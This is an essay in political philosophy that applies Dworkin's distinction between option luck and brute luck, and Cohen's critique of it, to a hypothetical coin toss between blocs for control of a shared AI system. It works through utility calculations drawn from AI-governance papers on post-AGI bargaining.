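# Consent, option luck and whether agreeing to a draw waives complaints about losing control of a shared AI

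## The draw, the parties and the complaints a loser could make

Several parties who share a powerful AI system and cannot agree on what it should do might settle the matter by lot. The winner decides what the system will serve, and the others live with the decision. A party that agreed to such a draw and lost would have almost no say over the system. Whether it would still have a complaint is a question about consent and fair distribution. In moral philosophy, a complaint is an objection that someone is entitled to press and others must answer, and to waive a complaint is to give it up by one's own act. Buying a lottery ticket looks like such an act, since few people think the holder of a losing ticket can demand the money back. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known account of why, distinguishing option luck, the outcome of deliberate gambles, from brute luck, the outcome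 of risks that nobody took on in that way. His account is harder to apply to a shared AI, because the stake may be a party's whole future and because the result also binds people who bought no ticket.

### Sharing one AI

Two states, two companies or a couple might build or buy one machine to act for both of them. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) treats this as a bargaining problem. The two sides negotiate how much the machine will favour each of them, and if they can't agree, they obtain separate machines, which may then compete. The couple could end up with household robots that work against each other, and the states with an arms race in which each has less time to make sure its own system is safe. A party's fallback is what it would face if the talks failed, and much of what follows depends on how bad that fallback is.

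The problem also arises without joint ownership. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that any AI whose decisions affect more than one person has to reconcile their different wishes. They add that the usual training method, which pools the judgements of many human raters, largely sidesteps the question of how to do this.

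In a negotiated compromise, the system serves everybody to some extent. The simplest version that Critch considers gives the machine a single goal, a weighted sum $w^1U^1 + w^2U^2$ of what the two sides want, and leaves them to bargain over the weights. He shows that when the sides hold different beliefs about the world, fixed weights can leave both worse off than necessary. Voting rules can serve a similar purpose. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a joint project with nine founding countries. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most matters alone, but choosing the system's goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

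A fixed division gives each party its own piece to use as it likes. *Carving up the future* cites the example of Spain and Portugal, which divided the Americas within fifteen months of Columbus's return in 1493, with no maps and no consensus that he had found a new continent. The people who lived there had no part in the talks. Some schemes mix division with compromise. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes one such scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, countries, or the companies and people in them, give AIs their own values, the AIs bargain over the conflicts, and an auction eventually decides how many galaxies each party gets.

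A draw gives all the control to one party, chosen by chance. Critch's mathematics already includes one. He assumes that the machine can generate a random number before it receives any input and use it to choose between two policies, following the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise, without ever switching afterwards. Since $p$ can take any value from 0 to 1, the parties can also bargain over the odds. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) works through a case of this kind, in which two agents have agreed to let a lottery select one of three outcomes but still have to find a lottery that both will accept. Agreeing to a draw therefore means agreeing to particular odds over particular prizes.

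A draw is a poor choice where an obvious compromise exists. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) makes this point about random dictatorship, the rule that picks one person by chance and does what that person wants, because the person picked has no reason to compromise. A draw can be useful when a compromise is worthless to both sides. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined one AI that wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples, where anything less counts for nothing. An equal split would therefore be worthless to both. A merged system that maximised the sum of the two goals would pursue whichever was even slightly likelier to succeed, so the other side would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that the weaker side should agree only if the merger gave its own goal close to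 a 50 per cent chance, which a fair coin toss would do.

Governments are far from such an arrangement. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, their leaders agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On the published accounts, neither agreement creates a system the two countries would control together.

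### The coin toss between A and B

Suppose that two blocs, A and B, are at the table, and that a large population, C, is not. A and B toss a fair coin. The winner directs 10,000 units of future resources through the shared AI, and the loser keeps 1 unit. C takes no part in the decision and has to live in whatever world the winner makes. (Real proposals have their own C: Forethought concedes that its list of founding countries is unrepresentative of most of the world's population, and unjust to it.)

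The figures come from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), where they describe an uncontrolled race between the United States and China for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take nearly everything. Each country has an even chance of winning. The winner ends with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. The paper recommends that the two powers avoid this gamble by agreeing in advance to share, at 5,000 units each. A fair coin toss for the same prizes therefore has the same payoffs as the race the paper advises them to avoid, though it involves no racing.

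Whether the toss is sensible depends on what happens if somebody refuses it, and the example comes in two versions.

In version one, refusing the draw leads to a safe division of control, in which each bloc gets 4,000 units. The total is only 8,000 because dividing control wastes a fifth of what a single controller could have achieved. In version two, no division is on offer, and refusal leads to a race for the same prizes. Each bloc has a 45 per cent chance of winning and a 55 per cent chance of losing, which includes a 10 per cent chance that neither wins, say after a ruinous war, and both end with 1 unit.

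Before the toss, A and B can judge these arrangements only ex ante, by their prospects. Judging them ex post means looking at who ended up with what. A convenient measure of a gamble's ex ante value is its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a party would find exactly as good as taking the gamble, which depends on how the party values resources. To a bloc with linear values, the ten-thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, so the certainty equivalent of the toss is its average result, $0.5 \times 10{,}000 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5{,}000.5$. A bloc with logarithmic values, which Forethought assumes both powers have, cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 10,000 units score 4 and 1 unit scores 0, so the toss scores 2 on average, and the guaranteed amount that scores 2 is $10^2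 = 100$. The table also includes a moderately cautious bloc, whose utility is the square root of its resources.

| How the bloc values resources | Worth of the draw | Worth of refusing, version one | Worth of refusing, version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,000.5 | 4,000 | about 4,501 |
| Square root | about 2,550 | 4,000 | about 2,075 |
| Logarithmic | 100 | 4,000 | about 63 |

In version one, only the linear bloc accepts. It gives up a certain 4,000 for an even chance of everything and gains about 1,000 units on average. The logarithmic bloc would be giving up nearly all the value of its safe share, and it would need about a 90 per cent chance of winning to agree to the toss. Both sides cannot have a 90 per cent chance, so no weighting of the coin would suit two logarithmic blocs. If a logarithmic bloc signed in version one, it misjudged its own interests or the terms, or somebody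 pressured it.

Version two requires no assumption about how cautious the blocs are. The toss and the race offer the same prizes, but the toss gives each bloc a better chance of the large one, so any bloc that prefers more to less will choose the toss. The loser ends with 1 unit in both versions, but in version one it gave up a comfortable outcome it was certain to get, while in version two it gave up a gamble that would probably have left it with 1 unit anyway.

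### The argument for agreeing early

Forethought defends making some agreements before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up enormously, against the common view that weighty, lasting questions should wait. People will know more later, but some deals are possible only while nobody knows the outcome. For example, a householder and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but once it has struck they have nothing left to trade.

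The gain can come entirely from reducing risk. In the paper's toy case, two agents face two equally likely futures. The first agent has 100 units and the second has 25 in one future, and the holdings are reversed in the other. With square-root utility, each agent's expected utility is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$. If they agree to pool and split, each has 62.5 units in either future, for a utility of about 7.91. Both are better off by their own measure, though neither has produced anything.

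The paper uses logarithmic utility for the two great powers. A power with probability $p$ of winning the race has a certainty equivalent of $10^{4p}$, and its rival has one of $10^{4(1-p)}$. At even odds each figure is 100, so both sides prefer any split that gives each of them more than 100 units to racing. That leaves 9,800 of the 10,000 units to bargain over, which Forethought calls the surplus. The surplus falls to 6,016 when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and to 879 at 99 per cent. Both sides still accept an even split unless either side's chance exceeds roughly 92 per cent.

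The case for agreeing early is that the surplus can be expected to shrink as news arrives. If both sides reason well from the same evidence, today's estimate of $p$ equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold tomorrow. Suppose the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will move them to 90–10 in one direction or the other. The surplus will then fall from 9,800 to 6,016 either way. The expected surplus falls from any starting point, because the curve relating surplus to $p$ bends downwards everywhere, so the average surplus across a spread of possible values of $p$ is lower than the surplus at their mean. A side that is already ahead does gain leverage by waiting, but its rival can offer it a bigger share to settle today, and the surplus that delay would have destroyed is enough to cover the difference. Forethought adds a reason that an outsider could share, which is that two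 surviving powers leave more than one set of values in the world and some prospect of trade between them.

The arithmetic is sound given its assumptions, but it supports a draw less than it may seem to. Forethought's two powers swap a gamble for a guaranteed share. In version one, two blocs that toss a coin give up a guaranteed share for a gamble, which is the worse choice by the paper's own figures if they are as cautious as it supposes. In version two, the toss is better than the race, but a sharing deal would be far better still if the blocs could enforce one. The outsider's reason no longer applies, since a draw leaves one set of values in charge. The point about timing does carry over, because a toss appeals to both sides only while neither is confident of winning without it.

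Enforcement is the hard part of either arrangement. A power that becomes sure it can take everything has a strong reason to break its word. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the paper, objects that stronger parties have done so throughout history. The paper suggests that the two powers might grow in step, so that no single betrayal could be decisive, or might jointly build an AI-run force to police the treaty. Its conclusion is optimistic on balance. With a draw, the danger is instead that the loser will refuse to hand over its share of control after the coin toss.

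The worry Forethought takes most seriously is that people would sign before they were wise enough. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people, short of money and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold theirs for very little. The paper draws a useful distinction between two kinds of regret. Someone who insures a house that never burns may regret the premium ex post, but that doesn't mean the decision was wrong. Someone who later sees that their reasoning was bad from the start, however things turned out, regrets the decision ex ante. The safeguards Forethought proposes, such as clauses that would void a misconceived deal and caps on what anyone may stake, are meant to address the second kind.

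The basic case for these deals is that every party improves its prospects and nobody else is hurt. The second premise fits the coin toss badly, because A and B can each vouch for their own improved prospects, but neither can vouch that C won't be hurt.

### Five complaints

Suppose now that the coin has come down for A, and that B objects. It could mean any of five things.

1. It objects to being entered in the draw at all, because it never agreed, or agreed only under pressure that nobody should have put on it.
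2. It objects to how the draw was run. The coin was weighted, say, or A's agents tossed it twice.
3. It objects to the stakes. Even a fair toss to which everyone agreed should not have had 10,000 units on one side and 1 on the other.
4. It objects to losing. Nothing separates B from A except the fall of a coin, and B has 1 unit.
5. It objects to what A does afterwards with the control that it won.

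Someone who gives up one of these complaints need not have given up the rest. A card player who sits down willingly can't complain about being in the game, but can still complain about marked cards. Lotteries raise a similar worry about cheating. According to *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025), most voters dislike letting one randomly chosen ballot decide an election, partly because they cannot tell whether the choice was random. The paper grants that this concern is reasonable, since somebody who disliked the first pick might have thrown it away and drawn again.

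The fifth complaint is also separate. B agreed that the winner should direct the resources, but did not obviously agree that A could use them to seize B's last unit or to persecute C. An agreement could limit how the winner uses the resources, and Forethought suggests such limits for holders of newly won resources, for instance to rule out building weapons. If the agreement sets no such limits, B's signature does not by itself settle whether A may do these things.

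The stakes are harder to separate from the toss, because B knew them when it signed. But B might have accepted them only because A refused to discuss any others. B could then say that it had agreed to toss a coin for control but had never thought it right to toss for everything. People disagree about whether knowing the stakes is enough to waive that complaint.

The complaint about losing depends partly on the other complaints, though they don't depend on it. If B signed at gunpoint, or if the coin was weighted, B may well get back whatever it gave up by agreeing to a fair toss, including its complaint about losing. C has waived nothing, since it did nothing that could count as a waiver. Even A, the winner, might have a grievance if B's threats had forced it to risk a safe 4,000. Only the complaint about losing belongs to the loser alone, and it is the only one of the five that B could still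 press if nothing were wrong with the entry, the coin, the prizes or A's later conduct.

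## Option luck and brute luck

Dworkin's distinction bears most directly on the complaint about losing. He drew it in a 1981 article, *What is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources*, reprinted in his book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). Option luck is "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", that is, whether someone gains or loses by taking an "isolated risk" that they should have foreseen and could have turned down. Brute luck is how all other risks turn out. In Dworkin's own examples, which Knight (2013) repeats in *Luck Egalitarianism*, someone whose shares rise in value has good option luck, and someone hit by an unexpected meteorite has bad brute luck.

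Calling a loss bad option luck therefore involves four claims: the gamble was deliberate, the loser should have anticipated the risk, the loser could have declined it, and the risk was isolated. The second claim holds whether or not the loser did anticipate the risk, so a bloc that signed without reading the terms could not plead surprise. The definition leaves "isolated" unexplained. A and B sign after deliberation, know the odds and the prizes, and can both refuse, so the coin toss appears at first to meet at least the first three conditions in either version.

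Dworkin allowed that the difference between option luck and brute luck can be a matter of degree. He thought that someone who gets cancer in the course of an ordinary life has bad brute luck, but that we may prefer to say a heavy smoker who gets it gambled and lost. Knight (2021), in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, objects that the theory still treats the difference as all-or-nothing. Suppose Megan stands where the chance of a meteorite strike is 0.00049, Melissa stands where it is 0.0005, and a risk counts as foreseeable once its probability passes a threshold between the two. If meteorites hit them both, Megan can claim full compensation and Melissa can claim nothing.

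### The price of a gamble

Dworkin held that people with bad option luck have no claim to compensation in the name of equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* and Knight quote passages in which he argues for this in four steps.

1. People should pay the price of the life they choose. The measure of that price is what others give up so that they can live it.
2. The price of a safe life is doing without the gains that tempt other people to gamble. Someone who stays out of a lottery therefore can't ask the winners for a share.
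3. The price of a life with gambles in it is the chance of losing. Someone who gambles and loses therefore can't ask those who stayed out to cover the loss.
4. If winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and both would miss out on a kind of life they preferred. The loser therefore can't ask the winner for a share either.

Nobody chose to stay out of the toss between A and B. C is excluded only because nobody offered it a place. If B has a claim, it is against A, so the argument rests on step 4, which depends on what the two sides wanted. That step is convincing for poker, because players who had to hand back every pot at the end of the evening would have no reason to play, and the rule would spoil the game for losers as much as for winners. But two blocs that toss a coin for control of an AI may not value the gamble for its own sake.

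Even keen gamblers don't want to lose, as Fleurbaey (2007) points out in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*. He is willing to hold people responsible for their taste for risk, but nobody has a taste for coming out at the tenth percentile of results rather than the fifteenth. He grants that pooling all winnings and losses from low-stakes betting would effectively ban it, and that governments may therefore have to let people take risks. But he thinks this is a point about good policy and doesn't make the losers responsible for their luck. G. A. Cohen had a related reply to Dworkin, and the "all-luck" egalitarians, including Knight, go further and would equalize the results of chosen risks as well as unchosen ones. Step 4 is still consistent with Fleurbaey's point if it says only that the losers would have rejected a sharing rule before they played.

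The argument also requires that everyone start with equal resources. Dworkin imagined immigrants on a desert island who each receive the same number of clamshells and bid for the island's goods. The division counts as equal only if no one would prefer somebody else's bundle to their own. Bundles can include gambles. A loser will envy the winner's pile afterwards, but if both could have had the same gamble at the same price, neither had reason to envy the other at the start. Without equal shells, the appeal to prices is no longer convincing, because what people agree to stake then depends on how little they had to begin with.

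The condition roughly holds between A and B, since the example gives them the same odds, prizes and fallback. It would not hold between a bloc with a 90 per cent chance of winning a race and a rival with 10 per cent. It fails completely between the blocs and C, because C had no shells. So even if the price argument succeeds, it settles only what B may ask of A. It cannot establish that A and B were entitled to toss for the 10,001 units.

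### Insurance against losing

People don't choose many of the risks they face, but Dworkin argued that insurance can make some of these risks partly a matter of option luck, because buying or declining a policy is itself a calculated gamble. Suppose two people run the same small risk of going blind, and both can afford to insure against it. One buys the policy, the other spends the money on something else, and both go blind. The blindness is bad brute luck for both, since neither could have avoided the risk. The difference in their finances afterwards is option luck, because it results from their choices about insurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if nobody sells such a policy, or the price is unreasonable, the loss remains at least partly brute luck.

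People born with a disability never had the chance to buy insurance against it. Dworkin proposed to compensate them at the level of insurance people would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), a set of lecture notes, raises the obvious objection that someone who never had a policy to refuse has not exercised any option. Hypothetical insurance may be a sensible way to set the amount of compensation, but it cannot turn a person's brute luck into option luck, which requires a real policy.

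Could B have insured against losing the toss? An outside insurer would need resources on the scale of the prize, so in the example the only possible insurer is A. The two blocs would have to agree that the winner pays the loser a fixed sum, say 2,000 units. The winner then keeps 8,000 and the loser has 2,001. For a logarithmic bloc, the certainty equivalent of this insured toss is

$$\sqrt{8{,}000 \times 2{,}001} \approx 4{,}001,$$

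compared with 100 for the uninsured one. The clause makes the toss forty times as valuable to a cautious bloc and brings it level with the safe 4,000 units of version one.

If A offered such a clause and B turned it down to keep its chance at the full 10,000, B's total loss is option luck even by a demanding standard. But if neither side could trust the winner to pay, insurance was not available, and B's failure to insure is no evidence that B was willing to take the risk. Dworkin's link depends on insurance being available, which here depends on solving the same enforcement problem that stands in the way of a sharing deal.

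### Gambles that nobody wanted

A cautious bloc that would have bought insurance if it had been available is an unusual gambler. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a distinction for such cases in a 2001 article that Knight discusses. In a "gamble proper", the gambler prefers the gamble to receiving its average result for certain. In a "quasi-gamble", the gambler would prefer the average result and takes the risk only because the available alternatives are worse.

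The square-root and logarithmic blocs both value the coin toss at well below its average result, so for them it is a quasi-gamble. The linear bloc is a borderline case, since it values the toss and its average equally. If the winner had to share equally and nothing were lost in the transfer, the first two blocs would prefer that to the gamble and the linear bloc would be indifferent. Step 4 of Dworkin's argument therefore fails for all three. A can still answer B's request for a share by saying that sharing was not what they agreed to, but that answer relies on the agreement, and Dworkin's account of prices doesn't strengthen it.

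Dworkin's argument against redistribution fits Dai's paperclip and staple AIs much better. Half the universe is worthless to each of them, so each would much rather toss a coin for all of it, which makes each a gambler proper. Requiring the winner to share would remove the chance of getting everything, which is the only thing they both wanted. Dworkin's argument is therefore strongest where the parties' goals make compromise useless.

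Knight has two objections to letting the loser's claim depend on this distinction. One concerns mixed cases. Suppose a gamble pays 200 with 95 per cent probability and 100 otherwise, while refusing it pays 100 for certain, and that a gambler proper wins it and a quasi-gambler loses. The winner seems to have a right to keep all 200, and the loser seems to have a right to 150, an equal share of the total. A compromise might give them 175 and 125, but Knight thinks that would still be unjust, because both were rationally required to take the gamble, so having taken it can't justify leaving one worse off than the other. An editor of the journal suggested to him that such conflicts would be oddities in a large population, where every attitude to risk comes with every kind of luck. That reply isn't available when there are only two blocs. If A loves risk, B hates it and A wins, the same compromise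 gives A about 7,500 units and B about 2,500, and it's hard to say which bloc that is fair to.

His other objection is that a trivial change in the prize can determine whether someone receives full compensation or none, which looks arbitrary. A person may prefer the average when the larger prize is 199.9 but prefer the gamble when it is 200, perhaps because they need exactly 200.

Some gambles are worth taking whatever one's attitude to risk. Knight calls a gamble dominant if it is better than the alternative in at least one respect and worse in none. He imagines two people, Lucky and Unlucky, who can each have 100 units for certain or take a gamble that pays 200 with 95 per cent probability and 100 otherwise. Any sensible person would take the gamble, and both do. Lucky gets 200 and Unlucky gets 100. Under Dworkin's definition, the difference between them is option luck, because each could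 have declined. But they made the same choice, and we can't infer from it whether either of them likes risk, so Dworkin's reasons for letting gambling losses stand don't seem to apply.

Version two of the coin toss is also a dominant gamble, since the race offers the same prizes at worse odds, and there is no more reason to say that B likes tossing coins than that Unlucky does. Knight also shows that a tiny difference can spoil perfect dominance. If the loser gets 100 while the safe alternative pays 100.01, the gamble is no longer dominant, but it would be strange if the loser forfeited the whole claim over a hundredth of a unit. The quality of the alternatives seems to be what matters, and a definition based only on whether a person could have declined leaves that out.

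### When every option is risky

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a farmer who must choose between a 75 per cent chance that cold will destroy the crop and a 70 per cent chance that floods will. The farmer chooses the first, and frost destroys the crop. The farmer took the risk deliberately and could have foreseen and declined it, so under a literal reading of the definition the whole loss is bad option luck. But the other choice was almost as likely to ruin the crop. The Encyclopedia concludes that a single loss can be a mixture of option luck and brute luck, and that the farmer's is mostly brute luck. Vallentyne (2010) similarly says in *Brute Luck and Responsibility* that theories of responsibility need a better account of how someone can be partly responsible for an outcome.

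The Encyclopedia suggests working out the mixture of option luck and brute luck from how far the person could influence the expected value of the outcome. Measured in resources, that gives a strange answer for version one, because averages don't reflect the difference between a safe option and a risky one. The toss averages 5,000.5 units and the safe division gives 4,000, so B's choice moved the average by only about a fifth of what the toss was worth, and most of B's loss would count as brute luck. If the safe division gave 5,000.5, the choice would not have moved the average at all, yet turning down that much for a coin toss would be the clearest case of gambling.

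Sandbu (2004) considered choices in which no option is safe and proposed the "least risky prospect view" of brute luck. On the natural reading of the name, the risk in the safest available option is brute luck, because a person must bear at least that much whatever they choose, and any further risk they take on is option luck. Sandbu notes that his view would redistribute more than Dworkin's solution but less than some of Dworkin's critics want.

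The following formula, which is not Sandbu's, quantifies this. If the draw carries a chance $q$ of total loss and refusing it carries a smaller chance $r$, the added risk is a fraction $(q - r)/q$ of the draw's total risk. If the draw does not raise the risk, the fraction is zero. Epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate how much of the lung cancer among smokers is due to smoking.

| Choice | Chance of total loss if refused | Chance of total loss if accepted | Part of the loss that is option luck |
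|---|---|---|---|
| Draw, version one (refusal means a safe division) | 0% | 50% | all |
| Draw, where refusal means a race with a 25% risk | 25% | 50% | half |
| Draw, where refusal means a race with a 40% risk | 40% | 50% | one-fifth |
| Draw, version two (refusal means the race) | 55% | 50% | none |
| Farmer's frost-prone option | 70% | 75% | one-fifteenth |

In version one, signing raised B's risk of total loss from nothing to 50 per cent. In version two, signing lowered the risk from 55 per cent to 50. B took the safer option and lost anyway, so most of its loss, if not all of it, looks like brute luck. B can say that it had no better choice and that it probably would have lost even if it had refused, but not that it certainly would have, because refusing would have given it a 45 per cent chance of winning the race.

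"Least risky" is also ambiguous. B could have surrendered and kept 1 unit for certain. In one sense, that was the least risky option, because it had only one possible result. Defining risk as the chance of total loss rules out surrender, but other cases are harder. Suppose A had offered B 500 units, 5 per cent of what was at stake, to withdraw. Accepting would have reduced B's chance of total loss to zero, so the formula would count the whole loss as option luck. Many people would say that the offer was too low for B's refusal to count against B.

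Sandbu anticipated this kind of problem. His generalised distinction depends on a prior theory of which sets of options are reasonable, and he warned that the theory might conflict with equality itself. If it requires that people have at least some minimum among their options, for instance, one may wonder why justice should not simply guarantee that minimum. *Catering for Responsibility* (2018) goes further, arguing that the distinction between option luck and brute luck can't tell us which outcomes people should answer for. On that view, people decide by rough intuition who was responsible and then describe the luck to match. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on threats and desperation as much as on luck, and we can't determine it from the numbers in the table.

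### Good reasons for taking a risk

The formula goes wrong in a different way in a case from *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice* (Eyal 2007). A woman he calls Acceptable lives in an American county where an earthquake strikes once in a thousand years, compared with once in a million years in some other counties. She could move, but it would be a nuisance, she is fond of her house, and nobody moves for such a reason except one neighbour, Saintly. An earthquake then destroys both their homes, and the government compensates only Saintly. Acceptable added 99.9 per cent of her risk herself, according to the formula. Eyal still finds it unjust that she gets nothing, and he lists eight other philosophers who seem to share the intuition about similar cases. Some extraordinary measure could reduce almost any risk, so if people forfeited a claim by failing to take it, hardly anyone would have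 one.

Cohen suggested to Eyal that Dworkin had chosen his words to exclude such cases from option luck. A person who stays put has perhaps not made a "deliberate and calculated" gamble. Eyal thought the words were more likely meant to protect people who act on impulse or bad information. Either way, Acceptable's claim seems to survive because avoiding the risk would have demanded too much of her. Avoiding it would not have demanded too much of the linear bloc in version one, which could have had 4,000 units just by asking.

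In the rescuer's case, the reason for taking the risk matters. Suppose a person is morally required to pull someone better off from a burning house, and suffers burns that need expensive treatment. The rescuer took a foreseeable risk deliberately and was physically able to decline it, so the burns are bad option luck by Dworkin's definition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia calls it implausible that the result is in no way unjust, even if the danger was so great that the rescue went beyond duty.

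Eyal's version compares two neighbours. One, Hero, lets his own empty house burn while he puts out the fire next door, where a baby is crying. The other, Inconsiderate, hears the baby but runs to save his own empty house instead. Both houses suffer similar damage, and the state pays only Inconsiderate, who did all he could to reduce his risk. Eyal concludes that a free choice to take a risk removes a claim only when the choice is culpable, meaning that it is also at least somewhat wrong.

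If Eyal is right, a bloc that signs in version two has done nothing to lose its claim. It may even have acted well, since the race risked a ruinous war that would have hurt C too, though it was not purely a rescuer because it also improved its own odds. But friendly poker is a problem for Eyal's proposal. Unless playing is somewhat wrong, the loser is as innocent as Acceptable, and the proposal would make that loss unjust as well. The rescuer case shows that a good reason for taking a risk can preserve a complaint, which is a weaker claim than that only a bad reason can remove one.

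The cooperator's case involves a prisoners' dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One knows the other may betray her but cooperates anyway, because she doesn't want to exploit someone who might be cooperating too. He betrays her, and she ends up worse off. She took a calculated risk that she could have declined, so by the definition she has had bad option luck. It still seems unjust that he should profit from her refusal to exploit him.

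The same thing can easily happen with an agreement to hold a draw. Suppose both blocs promise to stop their own AI programmes before the coin toss, and B stops but A secretly continues. B knew that A might cheat. If foreseeing and accepting a risk were always enough to waive a complaint, B could not complain about the cheating, and hardly any victim of a broken promise could complain either. The sensible fix is to limit option luck to the risk the parties meant to run. B agreed to risk losing the toss on terms that included A's honesty.

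### One toss for everything

The word "isolated" could mean that the risk belongs to one identifiable decision. Dworkin's remark about cancer fits this reading, because he speaks of brute luck where there is "no particular decision to which we can point as a gamble". The coin toss is clearly isolated in this sense, since the parties signed a single agreement to a single toss. But the word could also mean that the risk does not affect the rest of a person's life. A lottery ticket is usually isolated in both senses, but a draw for nearly all of a bloc's future is isolated only in the first, since everything the loser might later want to do depends on the result.

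The price argument gives some reason to care about the second meaning. Dworkin described the chance of losing as the price of a life that includes gambles, and such a life normally includes more than one. Suppose A and B tossed a fair coin a hundred times for 100 units a time. Each could expect 5,000 units on average, as in the single toss, but would have about a 96 per cent chance of ending with between 4,000 and 6,000. The chance of winning nothing would be one in $2^{100}$, or roughly one in $10^{30}$. Over many gambles a person's wins and losses roughly offset each other as they go, whereas the loser of a single toss for everything bears the whole loss and gets nothing in return except having had the chance to win.

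Dworkin conceded that there may be special reasons to forbid certain kinds of gamble, when he considered people whose bets on insurance would ruin their lives. Still, it would be odd to call B's loss in version one brute luck. Dworkin defines brute luck as whatever is not option luck, so a risk that fails any of the four conditions counts as brute luck, like a meteorite strike. But a linear bloc that turned down 4,000 units for an even chance of 10,000 has very little in common with someone hit by a meteorite. The size of the stake seems to affect how much of the loss a gambler should bear, not whether they gambled. Brouwer and Kloeg (2024) say in *Luck egalitarianism* that the theory needs a "principle of stakes" in addition to the distinction between the two kinds of luck, and Fleurbaey would not let any gamble take a person below a decent minimum.

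## Whether a chosen gamble makes the result just or only removes the right to complain

The clearest case of option luck so far is a linear bloc in version one that turned down a safe 4,000 units and lost the toss. Most people would say that the bloc has nothing to complain about. They might mean that there is nothing wrong with A having 10,000 units and B having 1, or that this is wrong but B no longer has the right to object. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Dworkin had confused these two ideas, and tried to separate them in his last published essay on luck and equality.

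### Cohen's argument

Cohen (2011), in *Fairness and Legitimacy in Justice, And*, distinguishes justice, fairness, unanimity and legitimacy. *Option luck, gambling, and fairness* (Butt 2012) quotes his definition of legitimacy, the property an outcome has when "no one has a just grievance against it". Cohen admitted this was rough, but he thought it implied at least that nobody can complain if the outcome is left as it is. Unanimity means everyone agreed to the steps that produced the outcome. Fairness concerns how people's shares compare, and whether anything about the people justifies the difference. The dispute is over whether a legitimate outcome must also be fair to be fully just.

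Cohen's test case closely resembles the toss between the two blocs. Two people have $100,000 each and are alike in every respect that matters to distributive justice, including a taste for gambling. Each bets $50,000 on a fair coin toss, which leaves one with $150,000 and the other with $50,000. According to Cohen, Dworkin would have to call this result entirely just because it came from option luck between equals. Cohen's argument against that verdict can be set out in six steps.

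1. Equal shares were fair before the toss because nothing about the two people justified giving one of them more.
2. The toss changed their shares but created no difference between them that could justify the change. They made the same choice, and there is no merit in calling heads rather than tails.
3. By the standard that made the equal shares fair, the unequal shares are therefore unfair.
4. Both people agreed to the toss, so neither has a just grievance if the result stands. It is legitimate.
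5. Agreement can make a result legitimate without making it fair.
6. The result is therefore legitimate but not entirely just.

Cohen supports the fifth step with a case that involves no gambling. The members of a group start with equal shares and then all vote to transfer half of what each owns to two particular members. Nobody can complain, and Cohen agrees that it would be wrong to restore equality against everyone's wishes. But he thinks the result is unfair, since two people are now much richer than the others only because the others wanted it. He says the same about the coin toss. The loser has no complaint because he agreed to the procedure, but his agreement did not make his share fair.

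Cohen chose the toss as the most favorable case for the view that option luck preserves justice. If it did not do so there, he reasoned, it never does, except by accident, as when a second toss happens to cancel the first. He was less sure how to describe the result. He mainly proposed that there is more than one kind of justice, and that a freely chosen gamble can satisfy one kind but not another. He ends the essay by deciding to rethink the problem.

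The comparison with the gift is questionable because the two recipients had better prospects than everyone else once the group had voted, whereas the two gamblers had equal prospects until the coin landed. Someone who judges fairness by prospects can agree with Cohen about the gift and disagree about the toss. Step 3 assumes that fairness is about what people end up with, but Dworkin counts chances among the things people can hold in equal shares. Cohen's argument therefore won't persuade someone who judges fairness ex ante. It does establish that inferring the fairness of B's share from B's signature takes a further argument.

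### Two replies

Williams (2013), in *How Gifts and Gambles Preserve Justice*, argues that choice can sometimes make an inequality just, not merely legitimate. He also examines how Cohen's criticism of Dworkin relates to Cohen's influential earlier paper, *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), which gave choice a large role. In a passage that Knight quotes, Cohen wrote that egalitarians should offer redress to the extent that a disadvantage "does not reflect genuine choice".

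When luck plays no part, it is easy to accept that choice sometimes makes an inequality just. Suppose two sisters inherit the same amount, and one spends hers on travel while the other saves. Few people would call the later difference in their savings unfair, because each sister has what she chose. If two gamblers bet on a coin toss, the inequality is harder to defend this way, because they chose the same thing and got different results. To call that outcome just, one has to say that an equal chance was itself a fair share, whatever came of it.

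Butt is willing to grant that the result of Cohen's toss is unfair, but he denies that we can learn much from it about other gambles. On his principle, an inequality is fair only if it "results from some morally relevant difference between persons". A stricter principle would also require the inequality to be proportional to the difference, as when Afua earns twice as much as Belinda because she works twice as hard. No theory that lets gambling results stand could satisfy the stricter principle, since being lucky is not a relevant difference between people. But under Butt's weaker principle, the results of some gambles can be fair. If a farmer tries an untested fertiliser and her neighbours don't, and her harvest is much better or worse than theirs, the inequality arises because she took a risk that they declined.

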